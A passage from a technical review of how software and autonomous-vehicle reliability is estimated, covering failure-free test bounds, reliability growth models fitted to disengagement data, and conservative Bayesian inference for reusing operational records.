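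Ashmore's calculation requires test cases that occur as often as they will in service, test hardware that behaves like the real hardware, and an automatic way to recognize wrong answers. It also assumes that the written requirements are correct. Recent research tries to reduce the number of test runs needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines random tests with symbolic analysis, which reasons about many inputs at once, to put confidence limits on a failure rate.

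These methods suit programs that handle separate, repeatable demands. Ashmore concedes that for software that runs continuously, demonstrating a rate of one failure in a million hours would take 4.6 million hours of testing, which he thinks is barely plausible. It is quite plausible for a large fleet, because the ten thousand delivery robots work that many hours every 12 weeks.

### When a fleet's hours can be added together

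Adding up the hours is valid if every machine has the same failure rate and the failures are independent. If the rates differ, the 3/T bound applies only to their average, weighted by hours. Suppose the robots complete their 20 million hours without an injury, with a tenth of those hours on a new version of the software. The bound for the whole fleet is 0.15 injuries per million hours. The new version has only 2 million hours, so its bound is ten times weaker, at 1.5 per million. If the operator then moves every robot to the new version, the weaker bound applies.

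Differences in setting have the same effect. If 1% of the hours were on steep streets, the bound for steep streets is 15 injuries per million hours, a hundred times weaker than the fleet's. A setting can be narrow. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives an example for a driverless car that specifies city streets, daylight, dry weather, a signalized intersection, speeds of 10 to 15 metres a second and one software version. It treats a nearby range of speeds as a separate case. With categories this narrow, even a large fleet may have few hours in each. Broader categories include more hours, but the operator then has to argue that the differences within them don't matter.

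The machines must face the same mix of conditions, but not all the same conditions at the same moment. If ten thousand identical robots receive identical inputs, they will all do the same thing, and the operator learns no more than from watching one. Their hours count as separate evidence only if each robot meets its own customers and obstacles. Salako and Muhammad note that even for a single machine, treating successive decisions as independent is at best an approximation, because road conditions at one moment affect those at the next.

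Shared software makes the robots' hours comparable, but it also allows one fault to stop every machine. Suppose the robots all depend on the same map server, and a fault in their software makes them drive blind if the server sends a certain malformed message, which happens about once in ten years. The fleet then has a 90% chance of completing any given year without this failure. After a year without failures, the operator adds up 20 million robot-hours and claims a failure rate of at most 0.15 per million hours.

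When the message arrives, ten thousand robots fail at once. Averaged over ten years, that is 1,000 robot failures a year, or 50 per million robot-hours, more than 300 times the claimed maximum. The operator mistakenly counted each robot's hours as a separate chance for the fault to appear. Because the same message triggers the fault in all ten thousand robots, the exposure for this fault was one year. The 3/T rule then gives an upper bound of three such events a year, and buying more robots would not lower it.

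## How well reliability growth models predict

The 3/T bound applies to a program that nobody changes. Most operators repair faults as they find them, so the failure rate should fall over time, and an average of past failures will overstate the current rate. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this decline and extrapolates it. Such models can forecast the next few failures fairly well, but they provide poor evidence that a system has reached the very low failure rates needed for safety-critical use.

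### A forecast from two numbers

Goel and Okumoto published one of the simplest models in 1979. It assumes that a program starts with about a faults, all equally active. Each fault causes failures at a rate of b per hour, and engineers remove it perfectly the first time it does so. A fault therefore survives t hours of use with probability e^(−bt). The expected number of failures by time t is the expected number of faults that have already shown themselves:

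m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

The failure rate at time t is the expected number of remaining faults multiplied by the rate of each one:

λ(t) = ab·e^(−bt)

To use the model, engineers record the running time at which each failure occurred and find the values of a and b that make this record most probable. Suppose they get a = 100 and b = 0.01 per hour. The program fails about once an hour at first. After 300 hours, e^(−bt) has fallen to about 0.05, so the engineers should have seen about 95 failures. About 5 faults remain, and the program now fails about once every 20 hours. The engineers should expect about three failures in the next 100 hours, and if they see ten, they have good reason to doubt the model.

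The formula gives equally precise answers about the distant future. The rate reaches one failure per billion hours when e^(−0.01t) = 10^(−9), which happens after only 2,072 hours, or about 12 weeks of continuous running. Data from those weeks could not confirm such a low rate. The model predicts almost no failures in the last 1,000 hours, and by the 3/T rule, 1,000 failure-free hours support a claim of only about 0.003 failures per hour. That is three million times the predicted rate, so the prediction depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

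### A worst case for the same program

In 1996, Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, kept the assumption of perfect repair but allowed faults to differ in how often they cause failures. A fault with failure rate λ survives t hours with probability e^(−λt), so after t hours it adds λe^(−λt) to the program's expected failure rate. A very active fault adds little, because engineers have almost certainly removed it by then. A very inactive fault also adds little, because it hardly ever causes a failure. The worst fault to have at time t is one with a rate of exactly 1/t, which adds 1/(e·t), where e is about 2.718. If a program started with N faults, its expected failure rate is therefore at most

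N/(e·t).

With 100 faults, the bound and the Goel–Okumoto forecast compare as follows:

| Hours of use | Goel–Okumoto forecast, failures per hour | Bishop–Bloomfield bound, failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.000045 | 0.037 |
| 2,072 | 0.000000001 | 0.018 |

The bound and the Goel–Okumoto rate agree at 100 hours, because the worst faults to have at that point are those that cause a failure once every 100 hours. At 2,072 hours, the bound is still one failure every 56 hours, about 18 million times the Goel–Okumoto rate. It would not fall to one failure per billion hours until the program had run for 37 billion hours, or more than four million years on one machine.

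The bound is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that, at every moment, all the faults have the worst rate for that moment. Real faults have a range of rates. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the rates are spread evenly over five powers of ten, the bound is about four times too high. They also derive a tighter version that uses the failure rate measured at the start of operation. For one generation of telephone switches, this version predicted the improvement from about one failure a day to about one a year to within a factor of three. In a later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they derive another less pessimistic bound by assuming that the logarithms of the rates follow a normal distribution.

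A more serious weakness is that the forecaster has to know N. In three of their tests on real failure records, Bishop and Bloomfield set N at about 1.5 times the number of faults that engineers had already found. A forecaster would not have had that number on the first day. They suggest estimating N from the size of the program, but opinions differ on how far to trust such estimates. A standard quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because its writers had no confidence in the available methods.

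If the program has twice as many faults (N) as the engineers thought, the bound only doubles. A small error in b can change the Goel–Okumoto forecast much more, because b is in the exponent. If b is 0.009 instead of 0.01, the failure rate at 2,072 hours is about seven times the forecast.

Most of the times between failures in the test records were no shorter than the bound allows. In an experiment with 31 known faults, the only failure that came much earlier than the bound allows was caused by a fault that a repair had introduced. The telephone switches sometimes failed more often than the bound allows, apparently because newly installed switches used parts of the software that earlier ones had not. Slow diagnosis also weakens the bound. If engineers need to see three failures before they can find each fault, the failure rate it allows triples.

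### Why later repairs help less

The choice between these forecasts depends on how much real faults differ in how often they cause failures. Suppose the program with 100 equally active faults also has ten much quieter ones, each of which causes a failure once in 10,000 hours. There is a 74% chance that none of the ten causes a failure in the first 300 hours. At that point they raise the failure rate by only about 2%, from 0.050 to 0.051 per hour, which is too little to notice in the log. But at 2,072 hours, when the active faults are practically gone, about eight of the quiet ones remain. The program then fails about once every 1,200 hours, nearly a million times as often as the Goel–Okumoto formula predicts.

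In 1984, Edward Adams published a study of the failure reports for nine of IBM's most widely used software products. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control*, reproduce his data, sorting the faults by how long a user would wait on average for each one to cause a failure. Averaged over the nine products, the figures are:

| Average time between failures from one fault | Share of faults | Share of failures users would see |
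|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The two groups of faults that cause failures least often contain 61.6% of the faults but account for only 2.9% of the failures, while the two groups that cause them most often contain 1.4% of the faults and account for 53.7% of the failures. The pattern was similar across all nine products, with 5,000-year faults making up between 31% and 34% of the faults in each. Faults that cause failures this rarely were found only because so many customers were running the same software.

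Repairing one of the most active faults therefore prevents over 3,000 times as many failures as repairing one of the least active. In the Goel–Okumoto model, every repair lowers the failure rate by the same amount, which is why the forecast rate falls so fast. The first repair lowers it from 1.00 to 0.99 per hour, and the hundredth lowers it from 0.01 to zero. In practice, active faults tend to be found first, so engineers remove them early and then spend more and more time finding faults that cause fewer and fewer failures.

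Littlewood and Strigini illustrate the diminishing returns of testing with the test log of a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Total running time had increased almost 12 times, but the estimated mean time to the next failure had increased less than four times. They report seeing this pattern consistently in their own work. They do not attribute it to the models, because a failure log contains little information about faults that have not yet caused a failure.

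The Musa–Okumoto model, another widely used one, builds in this law of diminishing returns. It assumes that each failure, with the repair that follows, lowers the failure rate by the same percentage instead of the same amount. If the rate starts at λ₀ and θ sets the size of each reduction, the expected number of failures by time t is

μ(t) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θt)

and the failure rate is

λ(t) = λ₀/(1 + λ₀θt).

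With λ₀ = 1 per hour and θ = 0.021, this model starts at the same failure rate as the other model and also expects about 95 failures in the first 300 hours. At 2,072 hours, however, it gives a rate of 0.022 per hour, or one failure every 44 hours, while the other model predicts that the program will practically never fail.

Both models also assume that repairs do no harm. Cobb and Mills report that Adams traced most failures to an earlier attempt to fix something else. They had a reason to stress this finding, because they were arguing for their own development method, which replaces much of the usual debugging. Even so, Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much one bad repair can raise the failure rate, and that most growth models either assume perfect repairs or average out the setbacks.

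Developers often repair machine-learning software by retraining it, which can change its behaviour on many inputs at once. Pan and colleagues describe an experiment in which Faddi and colleagues fitted growth models to the errors of an image classifier while attacking it with altered pictures and retraining it. The models tracked the errors better when they included the type and strength of the attack. But the classifier's accuracy sometimes fell during retraining before it recovered, and a model that assumes constant improvement would have missed those drops.

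### Scoring forecasts against later failures

Engineers can test a growth model on an old failure log. They might fit the model to the first 50 failures, forecast when the 51st will occur, and compare the forecast with the recorded time. They then add the 51st failure to the data, refit the model and forecast the 52nd. A log with several hundred failures yields several hundred of these one-step-ahead forecasts.

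Each forecast is a probability distribution for the time to the next failure. It might give a 10% chance of a failure within 1,000 hours and a 50% chance within 6,500. If the model is well calibrated, about 10% of failures arrive before the 10% point and about half arrive before the median. If 30% arrive before the 10% point, the model is too optimistic. A u-plot graphs this comparison at every percentage, and a perfectly calibrated model gives a diagonal line.

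Engineers can also use these errors to improve the next forecast, a method called recalibration. If 30% of past failures arrived before the model's 10% point, engineers relabel that point as 30% and adjust the rest of the distribution in the same way. This helps only if the model keeps making the same kind of mistake.

A model that is too optimistic early in the log and too pessimistic later can still appear well calibrated on a u-plot, so engineers also compare models directly. After each failure, they divide the probability density that model A assigned to the observed time by the density that model B assigned to it, and they multiply these ratios together as the log continues. Suppose model A predicts a mean of 8,000 miles between failures, model B predicts a mean of 20,000 miles, and the next failure comes after 8,000 miles. With exponential distributions, the ratio is about 1.37 in favour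 of A. That is weak evidence by itself, but 20 such results in a row would give a product of more than 500.

Comparisons of this kind have not identified a best model. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody could trust any single model in all circumstances or choose the best one in advance. They advised running several models on the same product's log and learning which to trust. Zhao, Robu and colleagues give much the same advice in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). They add that the plausibility of a model's assumptions has been a poor guide to its accuracy, and that a model can predict best for much of a log and then become less accurate than another.

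Scoring makes growth models much more useful. Littlewood and Strigini think it allows accurate predictions in many cases and, just as importantly, helps engineers see when to distrust a prediction. But it requires many failures. A good score on a log with one failure every few thousand miles is evidence about the model's forecasts at that failure rate, but very little evidence of whether it would be right at one failure in 100 million miles.

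### Forecasting disengagements

Driverless-car tests in California provide a large public record of a system that engineers kept changing. The state requires companies that test on its roads to report their disengagements and monthly mileage. A disengagement is an exit from autonomous mode, usually because the software asked the safety driver to take over or the driver decided to. Disengagements happen often enough to provide usable data for growth models.

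In *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, Merkel (2018) applied two models to the disengagement reports up to 2017 from Waymo (more than 1.4 million miles driven) and Cruise (about 141,000 miles). He chose the Musa–Okumoto model and the Gompertz model, an S-shaped curve in which failures arrive slowly, then faster, then slowly again, because they had fitted best in an earlier comparison across ordinary software projects. On the complete car records, the typical error of the Musa–Okumoto curve was about 2.5 disengagements for each company, while that of the Gompertz curve was 5.7 for Waymo and 7.6 for Cruise.

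Merkel then fitted the models to the first two-thirds of the months and forecast the rest. The Gompertz model, which had done well on earlier projects, failed altogether because the fitting program could not find plausible values for its parameters. The Musa–Okumoto model predicted too few disengagements for Waymo and too many for Cruise, with wide margins of uncertainty. Merkel considered the forecasts surprisingly good given the quality of the data.

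That seems a little generous. Merkel made only two long forecasts, one for each company, and they missed in opposite directions. He also fitted the curves to cumulative totals, which include all the earlier months, so even a mediocre forecast can look close on a graph. Waymo had moved much of its testing to Arizona by the end of the period, which left few Californian miles in the months he was trying to predict.

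Zhao and colleagues ran a much more thorough test, scoring the one-step-ahead forecasts of eight growth models on 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months. The Goel–Okumoto model was too optimistic, as expected from Adams's data, and two models that let faults differ in activity were too pessimistic. The Musa–Okumoto model was the best calibrated. Recalibration removed most of the bias from most of the models and brought their forecasts closer together, although it made the Musa–Okumoto model slightly worse. After the 400th disengagement, four of the recalibrated models were about equally accurate, and more accurate than the recalibrated Goel–Okumoto model. At the end of the record, the best forecast of the median distance to the next disengagement was about 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

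Waymo reported its mileage by month, but the models require the distance between one disengagement and the next. Zhao and colleagues therefore placed each month's disengagements at random points along that month's miles, and repeated the process to see whether the results changed. This means the individual distances used to test the models' predictions are partly simulated, although the monthly trend is real. As an easy remedy, Merkel suggests that companies report the fleet's cumulative mileage at each disengagement.

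The two papers also disagree about what a good forecast would justify. Merkel suggests that growth models might avoid the need for the huge test mileages that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Zhao and colleagues recommend the models for planning tests but say that they cannot show whether a system meets a very strict safety requirement. They argue convincingly that the forecast must apply to the latest version of the software, and the latest change may have broken the trend. The model cannot reflect such a break until the new version starts to fail.

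### Whether Waymo's cars were still improving

Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements by four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. They used monthly counts to estimate how much the rate of disengagements per mile changed each month.

Pan and colleagues also checked an assumption behind the usual margins of error, that disengagements follow a Poisson process. In such a process, the variance of a monthly count equals its mean, so a month with 16 expected disengagements should usually have about 12 to 20. The variance of Waymo's counts was about twice what a Poisson process would produce, and that of Pony AI's about three times. Clusters of bad months, new vehicles or different routes could all cause this. They widened the margins to allow for the extra variance, but this adjustment doesn't show what caused it.

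| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated change in rate per month | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | No |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | Yes |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | Yes |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | No |

Cruise and Pony AI improved, but Pan and colleagues think it is better to keep monitoring Waymo than to report progress. Zoox had driven only about 98,000 miles, too few to establish a trend. Min and colleagues had earlier analyzed the same period by following individual vehicles, and they also found reliability growth for some manufacturers.

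The result for Waymo need not contradict Merkel or Zhao and colleagues, whose models have its cars improving, because their data come mostly from an earlier period. Merkel's record ends about where the one used by Pan and colleagues begins. The 51 months in the Zhao study appear to run from 2014 to late 2018, so only about a year overlaps. The median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles at the end of that record corresponds to roughly 0.09 disengagements per 1,000 miles, close to the 0.083 that Pan and colleagues found.

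The studies also measured improvement differently. Merkel, and Zhao and colleagues, measured it over miles driven, using models made to describe a falling failure rate, while Pan and colleagues measured it over calendar months and allowed the rate to move in either direction. A rough calculation makes the results comparable. In the Musa–Okumoto model, the failure rate falls at most in inverse proportion to total mileage, so doubling the miles at most halves the rate. Waymo had driven about 1.4 million miles in California by the end of 2017, and the figures in the table imply another 2.7 million over the next two years. The model would therefore allow the rate to fall by up to two-thirds over those two years.

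The estimate of −2.1% a month amounts to a fall of about 38% between the first month and the last, with a 95% margin from a fall of about 70% to a rise of about 27%. That range includes no improvement as well as almost any decline the earlier model could have predicted, so the studies do not conflict. Waymo's rate had probably fallen a lot before December 2017, and two more years of data were too noisy to show whether it was still falling.

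### What disengagements miss

A disengagement usually requires somebody to intervene, so if a car drives dangerously and the safety driver does not notice, the event is not logged. Pan and colleagues therefore call disengagement a surrogate measure and warn against adding crashes, which are rarer and more severe, to the same count. The log also contains false alarms. Merkel included every reported disengagement because the descriptions did not show which had prevented a crash and which were only precautionary.

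Zhao and colleagues point out that as the software improves, safety drivers may come to trust it more and pay less attention, and so sometimes fail to take over when they should. The disengagement rate would then fall partly because the software was better and partly because drivers were less attentive, and nobody could tell from the log how much each contributed. Zhao and colleagues consider it potentially dangerous to treat the rate as a measure of safety, partly because doing so would encourage companies to reduce disengagements instead of risk. Merkel is more willing to use the rate as a proxy for avoidable crashes, but he also advises regulators against making it a condition of approval. A company could meet the condition by telling its drivers not to intervene in marginal cases.

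Mileage is also an imperfect measure of how much repair work has gone into the software. Merkel notes that Waymo tested its cars in simulation, on a private track and in Arizona as well, where it did not have to report disengagements. Engineers could find faults in any of these places and fix them in the Californian cars, whose disengagement rate would then improve without the Californian record showing why. If a company moves its tests from quiet suburbs to busy streets or bad weather, its cars may disengage more often per mile even though the software has improved.

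Finally, the disengagement record stops when a company removes the backup driver, which is when the record would be most useful. Both kinds of disengagement that Merkel describes need a driver who can take control, so the company's growth curve is then based on years of data about events that can no longer happen in the car.

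## Carrying a record over to a new version or setting

Reliability growth models need a log of many failures from successive versions of one program. Engineers who want to reuse a component often have a long record of good service somewhere else instead. A proven-in-use claim is the argument that a component is fit for a new use because it has worked well before.

### Identical component, identical conditions

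According to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021), IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts this argument only if the earlier experience comes from an identical system under identical conditions of use. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, also allows proven-in-use arguments about existing software components, and Salako and Muhammad note that it emphasizes explicit justification of the safety-relevant ones. Other fields have looser rules. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) mentions American medical devices, which can get simplified approval if they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and French railways, where a change must leave the system at least as safe as before.

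The requirement for identical conditions matters even if nobody changes the code. Suppose the delivery robots' obstacle detector misses one obstacle in a million in dry weather and one in 10,000 in rain. The robots meet 1% of their obstacles in rain in their first city and 19% in their second.

| Weather | Chance of a miss | Share of obstacles, first city | Misses per million obstacles, first city | Share of obstacles, second city | Misses per million obstacles, second city |
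|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 0.99 | 81% | 0.81 |
| Rain | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1.00 | 19% | 19.00 |
| Total | | | 1.99 | | 19.81 |

The failure rate rises tenfold with no change in the software because the rate is an average over the operational profile, with the failure probability of each kind of input weighted by that input's share of use.

An operator rarely knows the failure probability for each kind of input, but can still put an upper limit on the overall failure rate by knowing how the shares change. If no kind of input becomes more than k times as common, and each kind is as difficult as before, the overall failure rate will be at most k times what it was. Here k is 19. By the 3/T rule, a record of 500,000 obstacles without a miss supports a limit of 6 misses per million in the first city, and so 114 per million in the second. If the second city has snow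 and the first never did, the record provides no upper limit for the second city.

This calculation needs a log that distinguishes the kinds of input and the kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad describe a safety monitor in a driverless car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A coarse log would record four failures without showing which kind each was. They find that even assessors who try to use such a log cautiously may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

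Salako and colleagues think it reasonable to call the IEC 61508 condition "too Draconian". They accept that after any change, the old record is no longer a sample of the behaviour the assessor wants to predict. But small changes rarely reduce reliability drastically, so the record is still relevant evidence, though it is hard to decide how much weight to give it.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

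In Bayesian statistics, that weight depends on the prior, and few assessors can defend a complete one. In 2011, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, proposed a way to work with less. Conservative Bayesian inference fixes only the prior beliefs an assessor can defend and then assumes the least favourable prior consistent with them. It has five steps:

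1. Choose the claim, for example that a system fails at most once in 1,000 demands.
2. Choose a model of how failures occur. The usual one treats demands as independent, with the same probability of failure each time.
3. State the few beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is below one in 10,000.
4. Among all the priors that fit those beliefs, find the one that gives the claim the least support once the test results are in.
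5. Update that prior with the test results and report the answer.

The least favourable prior usually puts all its weight on a few values. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. It seems cautious to treat one in 1,000 as certain, and Bishop and colleagues recall similar reasoning during the assessment of Sizewell B. But the expert has said nothing about the other 1%, which could represent a system that fails every time. The chance of failure on the next demand could then be as high as

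0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01,

which is ten times worse than the supposedly cautious figure. A little testing removes most of this pessimism. After 1,000 demands without a failure, a system that always fails is impossible, and the same method gives a worst case of about one failure in 73,000 demands.

### An even chance that there is no fault

A belief that the system may have no relevant fault can have a much larger effect. The following calculation is a special case of a formula in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025). An assessor gives a 50% chance that a system has no fault that could matter in its intended use, and has no opinion about how unreliable the system is if it does have such a fault. The system then handles n demands without failing.

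If there is no fault, the system was certain to do so. If there is one, call the chance of surviving n demands x. The chance of surviving 2n demands is then x², so the chance of surviving n more, given that the system has survived n already, is

(½ + ½x²)/(½ + ½x) = (1 + x²)/(1 + x).

The assessor doesn't know x, so they must use the value that makes this expression smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives x² + 2x − 1 = 0, so x = √2 − 1, or about 0.41, and the expression equals 2(√2 − 1), or about 0.83. The system therefore has at least about an 83% chance of handling n more demands without failing, whatever the fault is. The even-chance rule, which uses only the record, gives 50%.

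The worst fault is one of middling activity. A very active fault would almost certainly have shown itself already, and a very inactive one will probably stay hidden for another n demands. The same calculation with other prior beliefs and a longer future gives:

| Prior belief that there is no relevant fault | Minimum chance of surviving n more demands | Minimum chance of surviving 10n more demands |
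|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 16% |
| 50% | 83% | 60% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% |
| None (even-chance rule) | 50% | 9% |

The advantage of showing that software probably has no dangerous fault, rather than that it rarely fails, is greatest over long periods. *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) considers a type of airliner whose fleet makes 3.6 million flights over its service life. If engineers could show that its flight-critical software failed only once in 10 million flights, the fleet would have a 70% chance of avoiding such a failure. If they could instead justify 90% confidence that the software has no dangerous fault, that chance would be at least 90%, however many flights the fleet made.

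The belief that a program has no faults is seldom justified. Bertolino and Strigini consider it plausible for a very simple program, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, or where engineers have proved that a particular kind of failure cannot happen. They think large telephone switching programs have a negligible chance of being fault-free. A developer's history with similar programs could be used to estimate the chance that a new one has no faults, but they found that nobody was collecting the statistics needed. They recommend realistic testing even when assessors believe a program is perfect. The first Space Shuttle software had a fault with a more than 1% chance of occurring at start-up, and the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system had one that was certain to cause the loss of the mission.

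A single failure also invalidates the argument, because it proves that there is a fault and the assessor has stated no belief about how often a fault would cause failures. Salako and Muhammad show that the chance of future survival that can be guaranteed then falls to zero, no matter how many demands the system has handled correctly. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence for a further belief, for example that even a faulty version would rarely fail.

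### Fewer test miles for driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock had examined the claim that driverless cars are at least as safe as human drivers, and Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the same claim. In their example, the developer aims for a death rate one hundredth that of human drivers. Before any road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the cars meet this goal.

The least favourable prior puts that 90% exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the human death rate. The odds that the cars are good enough therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Cars with the human death rate have about an even chance of driving 64 million miles without a death, whereas cars that meet the goal will almost certainly do so. Each 64 million miles without a death therefore roughly doubles the odds. Slightly more than one doubling is enough, so the cars need 69 million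 miles without a death instead of the 275 million in the RAND report.

If the assessor is only 10% confident, the starting odds are 1 to 9 and the requirement rises to 476 million miles. By the same formula, the assessor must be about 50% confident beforehand to need no more miles than RAND calculated, which is a lot of confidence in a car that is 100 times safer than a human driver and has not yet driven on a public road.

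Zhao and colleagues suggest that this prior confidence could come from a separate safety system that stops the car when the main software goes wrong. Such a system can be simple and avoid machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. But the researchers describe the problem of justifying strong enough prior beliefs about driverless cars as unsolved. Their method also requires many more miles after an accident. After one death, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 3.88 billion miles to claim at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a flat prior.

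The method is easier to use for machines with modest requirements. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a vehicle for inspecting offshore rigs that is allowed to fail up to once in 1,000 miles. With 90% prior confidence that the vehicle meets a goal ten times stricter, fewer than 1,000 miles without failure would be enough.

### When the new system is probably no worse

None of these calculations uses a record from another version or setting. To include one, the assessor has to state how likely the new system is to be at least as reliable as the old one. Salako and colleagues discuss several kinds of evidence that can support this judgment. Engineers may have removed known faults. They may have added an independent monitor that can shut the system down, in which case the new system should fail dangerously only in situations where the old one would have failed too. Or the old setting may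 have been harsher, with more of the inputs that are difficult for the system.

All of these leave some doubt, because repairs introduce faults, monitors sometimes cause harm, and engineers can misjudge which inputs are difficult. Salako and colleagues suggest estimating the doubt from how often similar changes have made other systems worse.

Even a small doubt has a large effect at first. Littlewood and colleagues take an old system with a known failure probability p and an assessor who is confident to degree c that its replacement is no worse. Before anyone tests the replacement, its chance of failing on the next demand could be as high as

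c × p + (1 − c).

If the old system failed once in 10,000 demands and a conservative assessor is 90% confident that the new system is no worse, the new system's estimated probability of failure per demand is about one in ten. If the assessor is completely confident, the estimate is one in 10,000, the same as the old system's rate, because a conservative assessor does not assume any improvement.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's distribution of possible failure probabilities as the prior for a new system, even when the assessor is certain that the new one is better. After successful tests, this seemingly cautious choice can make the forecast too optimistic. Suppose the old system fails either once in ten demands or once in 10,000, with equal probability. With this prior, 100 demands without a failure practically rule out the bad case, and the estimated failure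 probability is about one in 9,700. But an improved version of the bad system might fail once in 100 demands, which would make it harder to detect. It would have a 37% chance of passing the same test, and taking this into account raises the estimate to about one in 360.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a driverless car that has operated in a city in winter and will now operate there in summer, when difficult situations make up 9% of its driving instead of 14%. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, by the paper's calculation, 1,000 winter situations without a failure replace only about 120 in summer, or about an eighth as many. More winter driving helps less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable. The example is only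 illustrative, and the short paper omits the proof.

### Records of similar systems

An assessor may have records of several earlier systems by the same developer. Some assessors in the nuclear industry use two-stage models in this situation. Such a model treats each system's failure rate as a random draw from one distribution, which describes how good the developer's products generally are. The old systems' records help to estimate that distribution, which then becomes the prior for the new system's failure rate. Littlewood and Wright (1996) observe in *Reliability Prediction of a Software Product Using Testing Data from other Products* that assessors often weigh such experience informally.

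Littlewood and colleagues see two weaknesses in the two-stage model. The assessor needs a prior for the distribution itself, which is even harder to defend than a prior for one failure rate. The systems must also be similar enough to count as draws from one distribution, which is hard to show for software that does different jobs in different industries. Littlewood and Strigini's calculation from ten successful projects depends on the same similarity.

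### When failures come in clusters

All these forecasts assume that each demand is an independent test. But a driverless car that enters unfamiliar conditions may make several mistakes in a row, and a program whose internal data are corrupt may keep failing until someone restarts it. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model both the overall probability of failure and the probability that one failure immediately follows another.

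If failures are independent, a system that fails once in 1,000 demands on average has only a 1% chance of passing 4,602 demands without a failure, so passing is strong evidence that a system is better than this. If instead there is a 90% chance after each failure that the next demand fails too, failures come in clusters of ten on average. At the same average failure rate, these clusters are ten times rarer than single failures would be. The system's chance of passing the same test rises to 63%, so passing is only weak evidence that a system is better.

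Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. They propose treating doubt about independence as another prior belief and again taking the least favourable case. A second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), finds that if the assessor starts with too little confidence in the system, a long run without failures eventually lowers that confidence further. In some cases, a perfect record also supports less confidence than a record with a few failures. A likely reason is that a perfect record also fits a bad system whose failures are tightly clustered, whereas a few isolated failures are evidence against clustering.

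### How much a smooth prior assumes

Until recently, researchers had mostly solved these worst-case problems one at a time. The 2025 paper by Salako and Muhammad gives a general solution for systems that act on demand. The assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into any number of ranges and states a belief about each. The formula then gives the lowest justified chance that the system will survive a stated number of future demands, whether or not it has failed before.

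A complete prior can greatly reduce the testing a claim requires by adding assumptions the assessor never stated. With a flat prior, 4,602 demands without a failure justify 99% confidence that the system will handle the next 46. A second calculation keeps only three facts about that prior: how much belief it assigns to failure probabilities below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The same claim then takes 46,861 demands without a failure. Both calculations assign the same belief to each range, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from the flat prior's smooth shape within the ranges. If one failure occurs, the totals are 9,229 and 52,320.

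Salako and Muhammad also cite earlier work showing that, after a fault is fixed, it is more conservative to keep both the failure and the successes in the record and assume the repair made no difference than to discard the record and restart the test, though restarting may seem cautious. Under their general solution, the assessor must still decide which beliefs the evidence supports. The worst-case prior also differs for each claim, so a prior that is conservative for one claim may not be for another.

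### The objection that the prior decides the answer

One fair criticism of these methods is that their results mostly reflect the confidence the assessor starts with. In the driverless-car example, an assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no test miles, because 95% is the confidence the test was meant to provide. A developer who wants to shorten the test therefore has an incentive to argue for a high starting confidence.

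One reply is that every forecast from a failure-free record depends on a prior, and conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state it. A regulator can ask what evidence supports a 90% belief, but may not notice an assumption about the shape of a smooth curve. This is a good reason to prefer the method to ordinary Bayesian inference, but the assessor still needs evidence for the stated belief.

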